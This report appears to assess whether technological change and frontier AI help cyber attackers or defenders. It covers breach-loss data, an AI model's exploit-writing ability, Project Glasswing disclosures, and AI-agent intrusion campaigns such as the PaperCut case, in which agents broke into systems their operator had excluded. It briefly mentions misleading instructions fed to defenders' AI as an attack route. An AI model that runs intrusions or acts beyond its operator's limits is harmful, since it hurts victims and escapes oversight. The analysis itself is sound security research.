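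## Have losses grown as technology has changed faster?

If fast technological change helps attackers, their victims should eventually suffer more harm. Earlier exploits and late patches matter only because they can lead to break-ins, stolen money and interrupted business.

Healey and Jain sorted security statistics into threat, vulnerability and consequence, and asked what they would expect to see in each group if the advantage were moving toward defenders. For threat, defenders should catch intruders sooner, and attackers should need harder methods than logging in with a stolen password. For vulnerability, software should have fewer serious flaws. For consequence, incidents should be fewer and losses smaller. They found that the threat and vulnerability statistics had mostly improved, while the consequence statistics had mostly got worse.

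*Is Defense Winning?* (Healey, Jain and Dab, 2024), an earlier presentation of the framework, calls its indicators "good enough for now" for public policy and acknowledges that many are ambiguous on their own. It therefore looks for several independent sources that show the same trend.

### Intruders caught sooner, software with fewer flaws

The largest improvement is in dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and someone noticing. Mandiant's median fell from more than 400 days in 2011 to 11 days in 2024. Ransomware explains some of this, because its operators announce themselves when they demand money, but Healey and Jain report that the fall remains after controlling for ransomware. The decrease in IBM's data is much smaller.

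In 2025 the median rose again, to 14 days. Kutscher thinks attackers are getting better at evading detection. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans hired as remote IT workers under false identities. These figures cover only intrusions that somebody eventually found.

Even a large fall in dwell time may not prevent a theft. An intruder who needs two days to copy a database succeeds whether the owner notices after 400 days or 14. Attackers have also sped up some of their steps. Criminals who specialize in getting into networks often pass their access to a second group, and the median time for this handover fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

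Another threat indicator looks weaker than it did in 2025. Healey and Jain cited a drop of about a quarter in the share of breaches that depended on tricking a person. But in the second quarter of 2026, phishing and other forms of trickery were again the most common way in among cases handled by Coveware, a firm that advises extortion victims, according to its *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). Some of the attackers walked into law offices pretending to be IT staff.

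The best vulnerability series comes from Veracode, a company that scans software for flaws. The share of applications with no flaw from a standard list of the most serious web risks rose from 23 percent in 2010 to 32 percent in 2020 and 52 percent in 2025. That is a large improvement per application, but the total number of flawed applications may still have grown. The share with such a flaw fell from 68 to 48 percent between 2020 and 2025, so the total rose if the number of applications grew by more than 42 percent.

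According to Aspen Digital, the share of applications with flaws left unfixed for more than a year also rose, from 42 to 49 percent, largely because developers were busy adding features. The pace of change plausibly does harm here, since the same people write new features and repair old ones.

### Losses since 2008

Healey and Jain took most of their long-run figures on consequences from the Cyentia Institute, a research firm. Its *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) uses a database of more than 150,000 incidents that became public through company filings, lawsuits and breach notices. The dollar amounts are adjusted for inflation.

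| | 2008 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents per quarter | about 450 | about 3,000 | 6.7 times |
| Chance that a typical firm has an incident within a year | 2.5% | 9.3% | 3.7 times |
| Median loss per incident | $190,000 | $2.9 million | 15 times |
| Loss at the 90th percentile | $6.0 million | $28.5 million | 4.8 times |
| Median loss as a share of the firm's revenue | 0.08% | 0.65% | 7.8 times |

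The first row is usually quoted as a 650 percent increase, which would be 7.5 times, but the rounded counts give 6.7.

These losses are mainly direct costs in public records, such as the cost of responding to a break-in, and leave out most indirect harm. Healey and Jain give some signs that indirect harm has grown too. No government had declared an emergency over a computer attack before 2015, and several have since. After the 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the American health system, senior White House officials met daily for more than a week.

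Healey and Jain suggest that losses could rise even as defense improves if pressure from defenders drives the weakest attackers out of business and leaves fewer but more dangerous ones. Their data don't test this, and the recent ransomware market doesn't fit it well. In the third quarter of 2026, no group accounted for more than 6 percent of Coveware's cases, and lone operators were among the most common attackers.

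### Losses in 2025 and 2026

Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses from internet crime in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). That was 26 percent more than in 2024 and about twenty times the 2015 total. Complaints grew only 3.5 times over that decade, from 288,000 to just over a million, so most of the growth came from larger losses per complaint, which rose on average from under $4,000 to about $20,700.

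Very little of this money was lost to attacks that patches prevent. Fraud accounted for 85 percent, and fake cryptocurrency investments alone for $7.2 billion. The five crimes the FBI classes as cyber threats (data breaches, ransomware, malware, botnets and SIM swaps) accounted for about $518 million, or 2.5 percent. The true share is higher, because some frauds begin with a hacked email account and the $32 million ransomware figure normally leaves out lost business and repairs. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover alone did more than $2.5 billion of economic damage.

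Cryptocurrency figured in more than half of the reported losses, and these losses still grew by 22 percent in 2025. Bitcoin is more than fifteen years old, so a pace effect should have begun to fade by now. This looks more like a level effect, because irreversible payments are part of how the technology works.

Ransomware payments have not risen in the same way. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis tracked about $820 million in payments in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* notes that this was less than in 2020 or 2021. The 8 percent decline compares the first count for 2025 with a revised count for 2024. Chainalysis first put the 2024 total at $813 million and later raised it to $892 million as it traced more payments. Payments were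 roughly flat from 2024 to 2025 if the first counts are compared.

Ransomware gangs claimed 50 percent more attacks in the same year, so they earned about a third less per claimed attack. Growth slowed in the first half of 2026. Inside IT's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026) reports that the security company Bitdefender counted 4,641 claimed attacks, up from 4,381 a year earlier. Gangs have reason to exaggerate, so the trend is more useful than the totals.

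Attackers earn less partly because fewer victims pay. Chainalysis put the share who paid at 28 percent in 2025, a record low. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that nearly 80 percent of incidents in the third quarter of 2026 ended without a payment. In a survey by the security company Sophos, 48 percent of victims whose data was encrypted paid, but attackers encrypted data in only 56 percent of the attacks covered. If the other victims never paid, about 27 percent of all victims did, which is close to Chainalysis's figure.

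Victims who don't pay still have to rebuild. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that the median payment fell while the average cost of recovery rose. Ransom revenue measures what attackers earn, so it can fall while the damage grows.

Insurance claims give a less alarming picture than complaints to the FBI. At the insurer Coalition, claims became 3 percent more frequent in 2025 but the average claim fell by 19 percent to $116,000, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). Losses per policyholder therefore fell by about 17 percent. At Chubb, another insurer, the average claim fell by about a third for small firms and nearly doubled for large ones, according to Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026). Large firms also made a third fewer claims, so their losses per policy rose by no more than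 about a third. Insured companies have to meet their insurer's security requirements, so they are probably better protected than most.

### What else grew

Losses can rise twentyfold without any help from the pace of change, because several other things grew during the same years.

The most important of these is dependence on computers. In its report for 2024, the FBI linked the growth of internet crime to nearly every part of life having become connected. A company that takes a tenth of its orders online loses little when its website goes down, while a company that takes all of them online may have to stop trading. If technology froze today, both would stay as exposed as they are now, so this exposure comes from how much they depend on computers rather than how fast technology is changing.

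Reporting rules also changed, and the Cyentia Institute credits disclosure laws with some of the early growth in its incident count. But these laws can't explain the higher median loss, because they mostly reveal small incidents, which should lower the median. Penalties also count as losses, and IBM attributed the record cost of American data breaches in 2025 partly to higher regulatory fines, according to ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*.

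Attackers also found a more profitable business in charging victims to get their own systems back. The median ransomware loss in the Cyentia data rose about twentyfold, from $155,500 to $3.2 million. The median loss from other intrusions only doubled, to $1.3 million, and the 90th percentile fell from $221 million to $7.4 million. Much of the fifteenfold rise in the overall median therefore comes from larger ransomware losses and from ransomware's growing share of all incidents.

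Dividing losses by the amount of activity exposed to attack corrects the first of these problems. Healey and Jain compare this to carbon emissions, which some countries have cut while their economies grew. The Cyentia figures allow a first step, since they can be measured against the victim's revenue, which reduces the increase in losses from 15 times to 7.8 times.

Revenue is only a rough measure of how much a firm depends on computers. Suppose, for illustration, that a typical firm needed computers to earn 10 percent of its revenue in 2008 and 60 percent in 2024. Because that share grew sixfold, the loss per dollar of computer-dependent revenue grew by only about 30 percent. If the share had merely doubled, the loss per dollar would have grown almost fourfold. Neither Cyentia nor the FBI measures this share, so their data can't show how much losses have grown relative to dependence.

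The same correction changes the FBI's total less. The US economy grew by about two-thirds in dollar terms between 2015 and 2025, so reported losses grew about twelvefold relative to it. Online activity grew faster, but even if it had quadrupled, losses per unit of activity would be about five times as high. Most of those losses are fraud, so the increase is better evidence that online fraud has become more profitable than that attackers are getting to new software before defenders.

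### Do faster-changing organizations lose more?

Total losses can't separate pace from everything else that grew with it, so comparisons between organizations are more promising.

Since 2008, the yearly chance of an incident has more than doubled for firms with revenues below $100 million and fallen by a third to a half for firms above $100 billion, according to the Cyentia Institute. Its researchers speculate that small firms went digital faster than they could learn to defend themselves, while large firms could afford to keep up. If so, money can shorten the lag between adopting technology and learning to secure it. But the researchers also say their data don't show the causes, and criminals may simply have turned to easier targets.

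The change in losses varied even more by industry. In professional services the median loss rose from $58,500 to $1.5 million. In retail it fell from $6.5 million to $142,000, even as shops moved much of their trade online. The researchers suspect that the card industry's security rules and chip cards limited how much data a thief could take from a shop. The 2008 retail figure may also reflect a few very large card thefts. Even so, the fall in retail losses doesn't fit well with the idea that rapid change raises losses whatever defenders do.

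The timing of incidents doesn't follow the pace of change closely either. Reported incidents leveled off from about 2013, while smartphones were reaching most American adults and companies were moving to the cloud, and climbed again from about 2019. The researchers attribute the plateau to attackers becoming stealthier, and the later rise to ransomware and the pandemic.

One series does look like a pace effect. Before the pandemic, attackers got in through remote-access tools in fewer than 1 percent of the incidents where the method was known. The share rose to 8 percent in 2020 and 30 percent in 2022, after offices had set up remote work in a hurry, and then fell to 10 percent in 2024. This fits the getaway-car argument, which predicts that attackers gain an advantage from a sudden change and lose it within a few years. But in At-Bay's insurance data, ransomware attacks through VPNs more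 than doubled between 2023 and 2025, so the weakness may have faded for some attackers and not for others.

Comparing the losses of fast and slow adopters can make speed look harmful even when it isn't. Suppose two companies both end up running 80 percent of their business on computers. One makes the move evenly over two years and the other over ten, and each loses $1,000 a year for every percentage point of its business that depends on computers. After ten years the fast company has lost $720,000 and the slow one $400,000. The fast company's losses are 80 percent higher only because more of its business depended on computers for longer.

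To separate the effect of technological change from the effect of dependence on technology, a study has to follow organizations after they finish moving to a new system. The hospital study by Li and colleagues comes closer to this than the loss data do. The hospitals still depended on cloud storage after its link with break-ins had faded, which suggests that the link came from the newness of the system rather than from dependence on it. Mergers could provide another test. When two companies join their networks, their systems change abruptly while their reliance on computers stays about the same. If break-ins rose and then fell back once the networks were fully joined, the rise would be hard to attribute to dependence.

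## Has AI so far helped attackers or defenders first?

Loss figures take years to settle, and AI systems that can find and exploit serious flaws with little human help have existed only since 2026, so the early evidence on AI consists of counts of flaws, fixes and attacks. In April 2026 a company gave a much stronger tool to a chosen group of defenders before anyone else. Researchers can therefore compare organizations that had the tool with organizations that didn't, an advantage over the evidence on the internet, phones and the cloud.

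### The jump in April 2026

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), reports that Claude Mythos Preview, the company's general-purpose language model, found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. One flaw had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. OpenBSD's developers added the flawed code around 1998, the year Ozment and Schechter's study of OpenBSD begins, so the flaw went unnoticed through the whole decline in flaw reports that they measured and two more decades of searching. A thousand searches of OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen other findings.

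The larger change was in writing exploits. In February Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, which was good at finding and fixing flaws but almost never built a working exploit on its own. Carlini and colleagues tested both models on flaws in Firefox that Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. The capabilities of Anthropic's models had therefore favored defenders for about two months, until Mythos Preview. Anthropic had not trained the new model to write exploits. General improvements in reasoning and coding made it better at both repairing and attacking software.

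*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimates the size of the jump. It combines about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released two weeks later, was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they had seen results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because several of the tests had become too easy to distinguish the models.

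A defender who had planned for the old rate of progress lost about seven months of preparation. The faster pace caused that loss, but it is small next to the nine years Microsoft took to protect connected PCs by default. If defenders turn out to lag years behind AI, most of that lag would have existed without the jump.

Epoch AI found less evidence of a jump in the ability to find flaws. The number of serious flaws that 21 large organizations published was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But spending also rose, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and weaker models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, had already searched their code with several AI tools when Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks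 the model's practical advantage in searching is mostly that it makes fewer false reports and better judges which flaws matter, which saves time for the people checking them.

### Defenders first, by design

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders through a program called Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public. The twelve launch partners, including Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, could use it on their own products and on open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organizations, then to IBM in May and about 150 more organizations in June.

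Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more in the long run, as fuzzers did after raising similar worries. They think attackers could gain in the short run if AI companies release the models carelessly, and that the transition "may be tumultuous regardless". The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because simple fuzzing soon runs out of flaws to find, as Lohn and Jackson showed, whereas Mythos Preview found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg that every fuzzer had missed for 16 years.

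In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) measured the effect of the head start by comparing 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms over the six months before and after the launch. Anthropic bars companies controlled from China or Russia from using any of its models, so none of the Chinese firms could join Glasswing later. Adding nine Russian firms to the comparison did not change the result, but those firms had published only ten flaws between them.

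Mosk compared the change in one group with the change in the other, so steady differences between them, such as size, do not affect the estimate. The Chinese firms had their own AI tools, so the estimate is of the effect of a stronger tool relative to a weaker one. On one test of exploit writing, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, and GLM-5.2, one of the most capable Chinese models, scored 21.4.

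Relative to the Chinese firms, the number of flaws the Glasswing firms published rose by about 120 percent, or about 36 more per firm each month on top of the earlier 29. High-impact flaws rose most, to about two and a half times their earlier level. The increase went well beyond the memory errors that AI finds most easily. The additional flaws had identifiers less than three months old, so the firms do not seem to have been publishing a backlog of old reports.

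Part of the increase came from the firms' own security teams, whose average rose from about 4 flaws a month to 32. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly because of newcomers. But established independent researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. For most established researchers the change was tiny, about one flaw fewer every two years, and some of the decline may have begun before the launch. Still, the shift suggests that a head start for some firms can help others a little, as researchers start looking for flaws at companies where the new tool isn't in use.

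It is less certain how much of the 120 percent is due to Mythos Preview. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by only about 40 percent, although Mosk had to end that comparison in May, before the June expansion and the largest increases. When he allowed for a separate effect from the release of Opus 4.6 in February, the estimate for Mythos Preview fell from 120 percent to about 60. That split probably attributes too much to Opus 4.6, because some partners were already using Mythos Preview in March. Both checks still show a real effect, but they also support Epoch AI's suspicion that weaker models with enough funding would have found many of the same flaws.

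### Fixes no slower

If flaws become easier to find but not to fix, the extra findings should slow repairs. Mosk looked for a slowdown in records from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys flaws from researchers, reports them to the makers, and records when each fix comes out. Glasswing firms did not become slower than other makers at fixing these flaws, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Mosk also looked at the organizations that package Linux for users, which had no access to the model. They kept shipping fixes for Glasswing firms' flaws in a median of one day.

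Even if repairs were no slower than before the launch, they could still be slow, since Glasswing firms had fixed only 28 percent of the Zero Day Initiative's reports within 90 days before it. The measure also covers only flaws that somebody has fixed and published. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, most of which were still secret at the time of writing. Mosk's firm-by-firm figures add up to about 340 flaws published a month by Glasswing firms before the launch, 675 a month in April and May, and 1,900 a month from June to September. The repair teams therefore had a much larger backlog than the early counts showed, and nobody outside the firms knows how much of it is left.

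### Did attacks fall?

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.42 percent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.92 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. The share measures how many flaws were exploited within a month, so its decline doesn't show that attacks fell by two-thirds.

But the share of published flaws that attackers use also falls when firms publish more flaws and attackers use the same number. Suppose firms publish 1,000 flaws and attackers use 14, or 1.4 percent. If firms then publish 2,200, the increase Mosk estimates, and attackers still use 14, the share drops to 0.64 percent. That is a fall of 0.76 percentage points with no attacks prevented, and the difference between it and Mosk's 0.92 is well within the margin of error.

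Mosk reaches the same view. He attributes the lower share to "dilution" and calls the decline "suggestive rather than established". When he counted exploited flaws instead, he found that the Glasswing firms published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers used within three months, both before and after the launch. He compared these firms with the 26 large firms outside China, because attacks on Chinese products come to light too late for such a short window. The median delay between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of exploitation is 175 days for Chinese firms and zero for Glasswing firms.

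The count is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about two-thirds to a rise of nearly 40 percent. Glasswing could have stopped many attacks, or attacks could have grown somewhat. If defenders were finding flaws before attackers, zero-days in particular should become rarer. They stayed at about four a month, but attackers had probably prepared most of those before April, so any drop would take longer to appear.

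Mosk's data do support the narrower finding that attackers seem to have left the additional flaws alone, both before publication and for up to three months after. They had the means to exploit these flaws, since the number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds, roughly in step with disclosures. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most rewarding flaws. This is reassuring only while their capacity stays limited, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* predicts that AI will remove the limit.

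The study also follows flaws only until the maker releases a fix, and Mosk has no data on installation. An attacker can still use a published flaw on any machine whose owner hasn't installed the patch. In Qualys's 2025 records, about a third of cases were still unfixed four weeks after CISA listed a flaw as exploited. If owners receive twice as many patches and take as long to install each one as they do now, they will have about twice as many known flaws open at any moment.

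Both groups of firms experienced the same year of AI progress, and only one had the strongest tool, so the study doesn't measure the effect of the pace of change. It is evidence that when defenders get a better tool before attackers do, they can use it to remove flaws, with no visible increase in attacks so far. We can't tell from it what would have happened if attackers had received the same tool on the same day.

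### The open-source backlog

While the partners searched their own products, Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. Many companies' products contain this software, and volunteers maintain much of it. By May 22, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Reviewers checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 90.6 percent were real flaws and 62.4 percent were serious.

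*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by that day Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all kinds to 281 projects, and that to its knowledge the maintainers had patched 97, or 6 percent. Anthropic calls these flaws "disclosed", meaning that it told the maintainers, not the public. Several maintainers said they had more reports than they could handle, and some asked Anthropic to report more slowly.

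The May figure partly reflects how recent the reports were. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and they took two weeks on average to patch a serious one. Each project had received almost six reports on average, so a maintainer handling one flaw at a time would have needed nearly three months to patch them all.

Later figures are a better test. In September, Garrity (2026) reviewed Anthropic's records again for the security company VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

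| | May 22 | September |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,545 |
| Fixed, by Anthropic's dashboard | 97 | 421 |
| Fixed, by Anthropic's detailed ledger | not comparable | 202 |

The dashboard and the ledger differ by a factor of two on how many flaws maintainers had fixed, and Garrity could not reconcile them. The May figure came from the dashboard, so the dashboard's later count of 421 is the one to compare it with. By that count, fixes more than quadrupled in about fifteen weeks, to roughly a sixth of all reports. At the same rate, about 93 a month, maintainers would need around 20 months to deal with the reports they already had. Anthropic was also holding some 23,600 suspected flaws that it had not yet reported.

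Garrity also doubts the quality of the reports. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 of them, more than the 202 that the ledger lists as fixed. Where both ratings are available, the AI rated 91.5 percent of the flaws as serious and the maintainers only 51.3 percent. In April, Carlini and colleagues had found much closer agreement between the model and hired experts, who gave exactly the same rating in 89 percent of 198 reports. Maintainers may agree less often because they know whether an attacker can reach a flaw in practice, while the experts judge only what it could do.

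Maintainers had already patched 18 flaws before they received Anthropic's report, so other people are evidently finding some of the same flaws. That is harmless when a maintainer finds the flaw, but an attacker could also find one that is waiting in the queue. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which a flaw is gone once the defender finds it, does not fit these projects.

Of all the evidence on AI, this backlog looks most like a pace effect, because the number of known flaws jumped within a few months and the number of people who could fix them didn't. It also resembles the temporary shock in Faghani's backlog model, since the number of suspected flaws grew by only 14 percent between May and September. But growth may have been slow because Anthropic searched less once it had more findings than it could report. If so, the next model or the next company to search seriously could make the number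 rise quickly again.

### Why companies kept up and volunteers did not

While testing the same model, Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws for one Firefox release, more than ten times as many as it had found two releases earlier with Opus 4.6. Firefox is open source, so open code does not itself prevent fixes on this scale, though Mozilla employs developers to work on the browser. Anthropic's business customers used a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes their results to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

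An engineer who finds a flaw in their company's product can ask whoever wrote the code about it and put the fix into the next scheduled update, all in paid time. A volunteer maintainer who gets a report from a stranger has to reproduce the problem, decide whether it matters, design a change that won't break the programs that depend on the project, and release it, perhaps after a day at another job. Maintainers were also receiving many worthless AI-written reports, so they couldn't assume that a well-written one was true. Better AI helps least with telling true reports from false ones, because it also makes the false ones more convincing.

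Anthropic also funded defenders, setting aside up to $100 million in free use of the model and giving $4 million to open-source security organizations. The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, was a launch partner, yet the monthly average of flaws Mosk attributes to it rose only from 8.9 before the launch to 9.5 from June onward.

The two records also count from different points, which makes the companies look faster. Mosk's data includes a company's flaw once the company publishes it, usually with the fix, while Anthropic's tally includes a volunteer's flaw from the day Anthropic reports it. If outsiders could see when each Glasswing firm first learned of its flaws, the firms would look slower, and the gap between them and the volunteers would shrink. It probably would not close, because 1,900 published flaws a month is far more than 93.

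### Attacks run by AI agents

Attackers did not wait for Mythos Preview to use AI. On May 11, five weeks after its launch, Google reported the first known zero-day exploit that criminals had developed with AI, according to Notebookcheck (2026). The exploit targeted a popular program for managing websites, and the group's planned mass attack never took place.

The best-documented attack of the year exploited two flaws in PaperCut's software for managing office printers. PaperCut published a fix on August 27. SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* (2026) reports that attackers were already exploiting the flaws by then. On August 31 another attacker, probably a Russian speaker, began preparing a campaign with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. GreyNoise (2026) reconstructed the campaign hour by hour. The attacker went from an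 empty workspace to the first break-in in just under four hours. The main wave started the next morning, reached 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour, and ended on September 2. In all, hundreds of agents broke into at least 440 servers at 395 identified organizations in 48 countries. Almost half of the servers belonged to schools and other educational bodies.

Mass break-ins at this speed are not new. Code Red spread far faster in 2001, but its first version took 16 days to appear after the patch, and every copy did the same thing on every machine. In the PaperCut case, preparation took an afternoon, and the agents corrected a fault in their own software halfway through.

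The attacker's tools were ordinary. The agents used a DeepSeek model, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that DeepSeek's best 2026 model did about as well on attack tasks as American models from four to seven months earlier. Any of the victims could have used a model at least as good, but they had too little time to patch or didn't act quickly enough. The main wave came five days after the patch, and most of the cases in Qualys's data take longer than that to patch. The PaperCut attack succeeded mainly because the attacker moved faster than the victims, and a freeze in AI progress would not have protected the schools that were still waiting to install the patch.

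The saving in labor does come from the level of AI capability. A single attacker handled 395 organizations, which would once have taken a sizable team or a much cruder attack. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* predicts that this saving will make neglected firms worth attacking.

The attacker found it easier to break in than to take control. GreyNoise saw it gain full control of the network at only 12 of the 395 organizations. The other 383 were not all failed attempts, because the attacker never followed up on many of them. But a standard Cloudflare filter stopped at least one attempt, and GreyNoise concludes that ordinary hardening still works. The attacker also lost some control of its agents, which mistakenly broke into systems in several countries on its list of places to avoid, including China and Kazakhstan.

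In other cases, attackers used tools that anyone could get. UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes an agent that chose targets and launched attacks after a single instruction from a person, until the targets' careful configuration stopped it. Moses reports on Amazon's security blog that a Russian-speaking criminal broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries with the help of commercial AI services. In October and November, Amazon's decoy machines also recorded criminals running campaigns on ARTEX, a free set of AI agents for security testing. By June, Glasswing had given roughly 200 organizations a lead over such attackers in finding flaws, but it did not give a school with an old print server the means to install the patch.

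### Before the fix

PHP, the programming language behind a large majority of websites, had the most serious flaws of the autumn. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI credits AI with finding them before attackers did. But Moses reports that on October 17, when only the people preparing the fix were supposed to know about the flaws, someone using an anonymous internet address tried to exploit them on one of Amazon's decoys. PHP's developers released the fix on October 21, so the time-to-exploit was about −4 days. By the logic of Glasswing, finding the flaws first should have given defenders a clear win.

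Amazon's record does not show whether the attacker learned of the flaws from a leak or found them independently. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, adds that a small team of maintainers had known of the bug for two years. In that case AI's discovery mattered less than it seemed, because people already knew of the bug and had been slow to act on it.

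Large-scale attacks began soon after the fix came out, and many servers were running outdated versions of PHP, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Two days after the fix, Fadilpašić (2026), in *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*, reported that attackers had "limited success" despite a huge rise in attempts. Within a week, hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and entered a network with ties to the US government, according to Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*.

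Attackers may not need a leak to find a flaw before its fix is released. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, shared a fix for a security problem so that other developers could discuss it. Developers normally discuss such a fix for a few days and release it within a week or two. Willison (2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's account that probes for the flaw reached his website "within about ten minutes". *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of a further test, in which Madhavapeddy asked his own AI agents to look for the flaw and they found it, though he had told them only roughly what it was about.

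This is one maintainer's experience, and a probe is not a break-in. But if it is typical, discussing a fix in public for two weeks now leaves users exposed for almost all of that time. The same discussion was safe when attackers needed a month to write an exploit.

Part of the advantage attackers get from reading fixes would fade if technology stopped changing. The custom of discussing fixes in public dates from a time when few people could work out an attack from a code change, and projects can drop it. The rest of the advantage would remain, because users can't install a fix without getting the changed code, and capable AI agents can read that too.

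The head start did not extend to small maintainers such as Madhavapeddy. A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes him saying that they did not yet have access to the most capable models and asking Project Glasswing to let the OCaml team in. In the meantime, he was checking his code with publicly available models from Anthropic and DeepSeek, similar to those the attackers were using.

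## How long would an attackers' advantage from AI last, and what would shorten it?

Most people who have written about AI and computer security expect defenders to have the advantage eventually. They disagree about how long that will take, and some doubt that the balance between attackers and defenders will ever stabilize.

### A rough period, then safer software

Carlini and colleagues made the best-known version of this forecast by comparing language models with fuzzers. Attackers used large-scale fuzzers to find flaws faster, but defenders then began running them continuously on important open-source programs, through projects such as OSS-Fuzz. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the same course once developers use them to remove flaws before releasing new code. They also say that attacks have kept the same basic form since about 2006, and that AI could change that.

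More thorough searching by defenders could also shorten the advantage. Searching for flaws used to take scarce expert labor, so attackers and defenders each examined a small part of the world's software, and rarely the same part. That put both sides in the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where more searching helps attackers. AI can read every file in a program, and defenders who search that thoroughly find nearly everything an attacker would.

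Suppose that one thorough search by a strong model finds 75 percent of the serious flaws in some old code. Later models, however good, can find at most a third as many in the same code, so the first search causes the largest shock.

Finding flaws in software that people already use can also help attackers, though, because they can learn from the fix. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview write exploits given only a flaw's public identifier and the code change that fixed it. This used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. One of the harder exploits, which gave an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine, took under a day and cost less than $2,000.

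How much this matters depends on who maintains the software. Bruce Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security), expects new programs to favor defenders. He also thinks people will increasingly have AI write small programs on demand and delete them after use, which gives attackers little to study. He worries about old software, because security cameras, refrigerators and the control equipment in refineries and power grids often have no team writing updates, and some can't be updated at all. He is less confident that AI can repair such software than that it can find the flaws, because repairs take more testing and a broader understanding of the system. If defenders can't patch old software, he expects attackers to concentrate on it.

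### Why the calm might not come

The forecast assumes that searchers eventually run out of flaws to find. Simple fuzzers do, but Lohn and Jackson found no such limit in the formula that described people hunting for bug bounties. AI could follow either pattern. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl after other AI tools had searched it, which suggests that a few good searches can find nearly all of a program's flaws. But it also found an old flaw in OpenBSD that an attacker could reach only by combining two mistakes, one of them normally harmless, with a number so large that the computer's arithmetic wrapped around. If many flaws are like that, each new generation of models may find some that the previous one missed, and each release would start another rough period before the last one had ended.

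Carlini and colleagues see no reason to think that AI's hacking ability will level off at Mythos Preview. This is in tension with their forecast of a new equilibrium, which can arrive only if progress slows or defenders learn to adjust as fast as the tools change.

Even perfect software would leave attackers other ways in. Exploits were the entry point for only about a third of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025. Schneier expects attackers to turn to tricking users and feeding misleading instructions to defenders' AI systems, a weakness that may never go away completely. A commentary from RUSI, a British defense think tank, suggests that if both sides have comparable tools, the advantage will shift to areas where people still make a difference, such as insiders and attacks on physical equipment.

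Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron are gloomier in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier on Security. They point out that AI can help attackers by being faster than human hackers or working on more targets at once, even if it isn't more skilled. They think attacks could accelerate beyond society's ability to handle them, although they call their forecasts speculation.

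### How fast is AI's hacking ability growing?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks models' cyber abilities by the length of task they can complete alone, measured by how long a human expert would need. The tasks include finding and exploiting weaknesses in a small test system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 80 percent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

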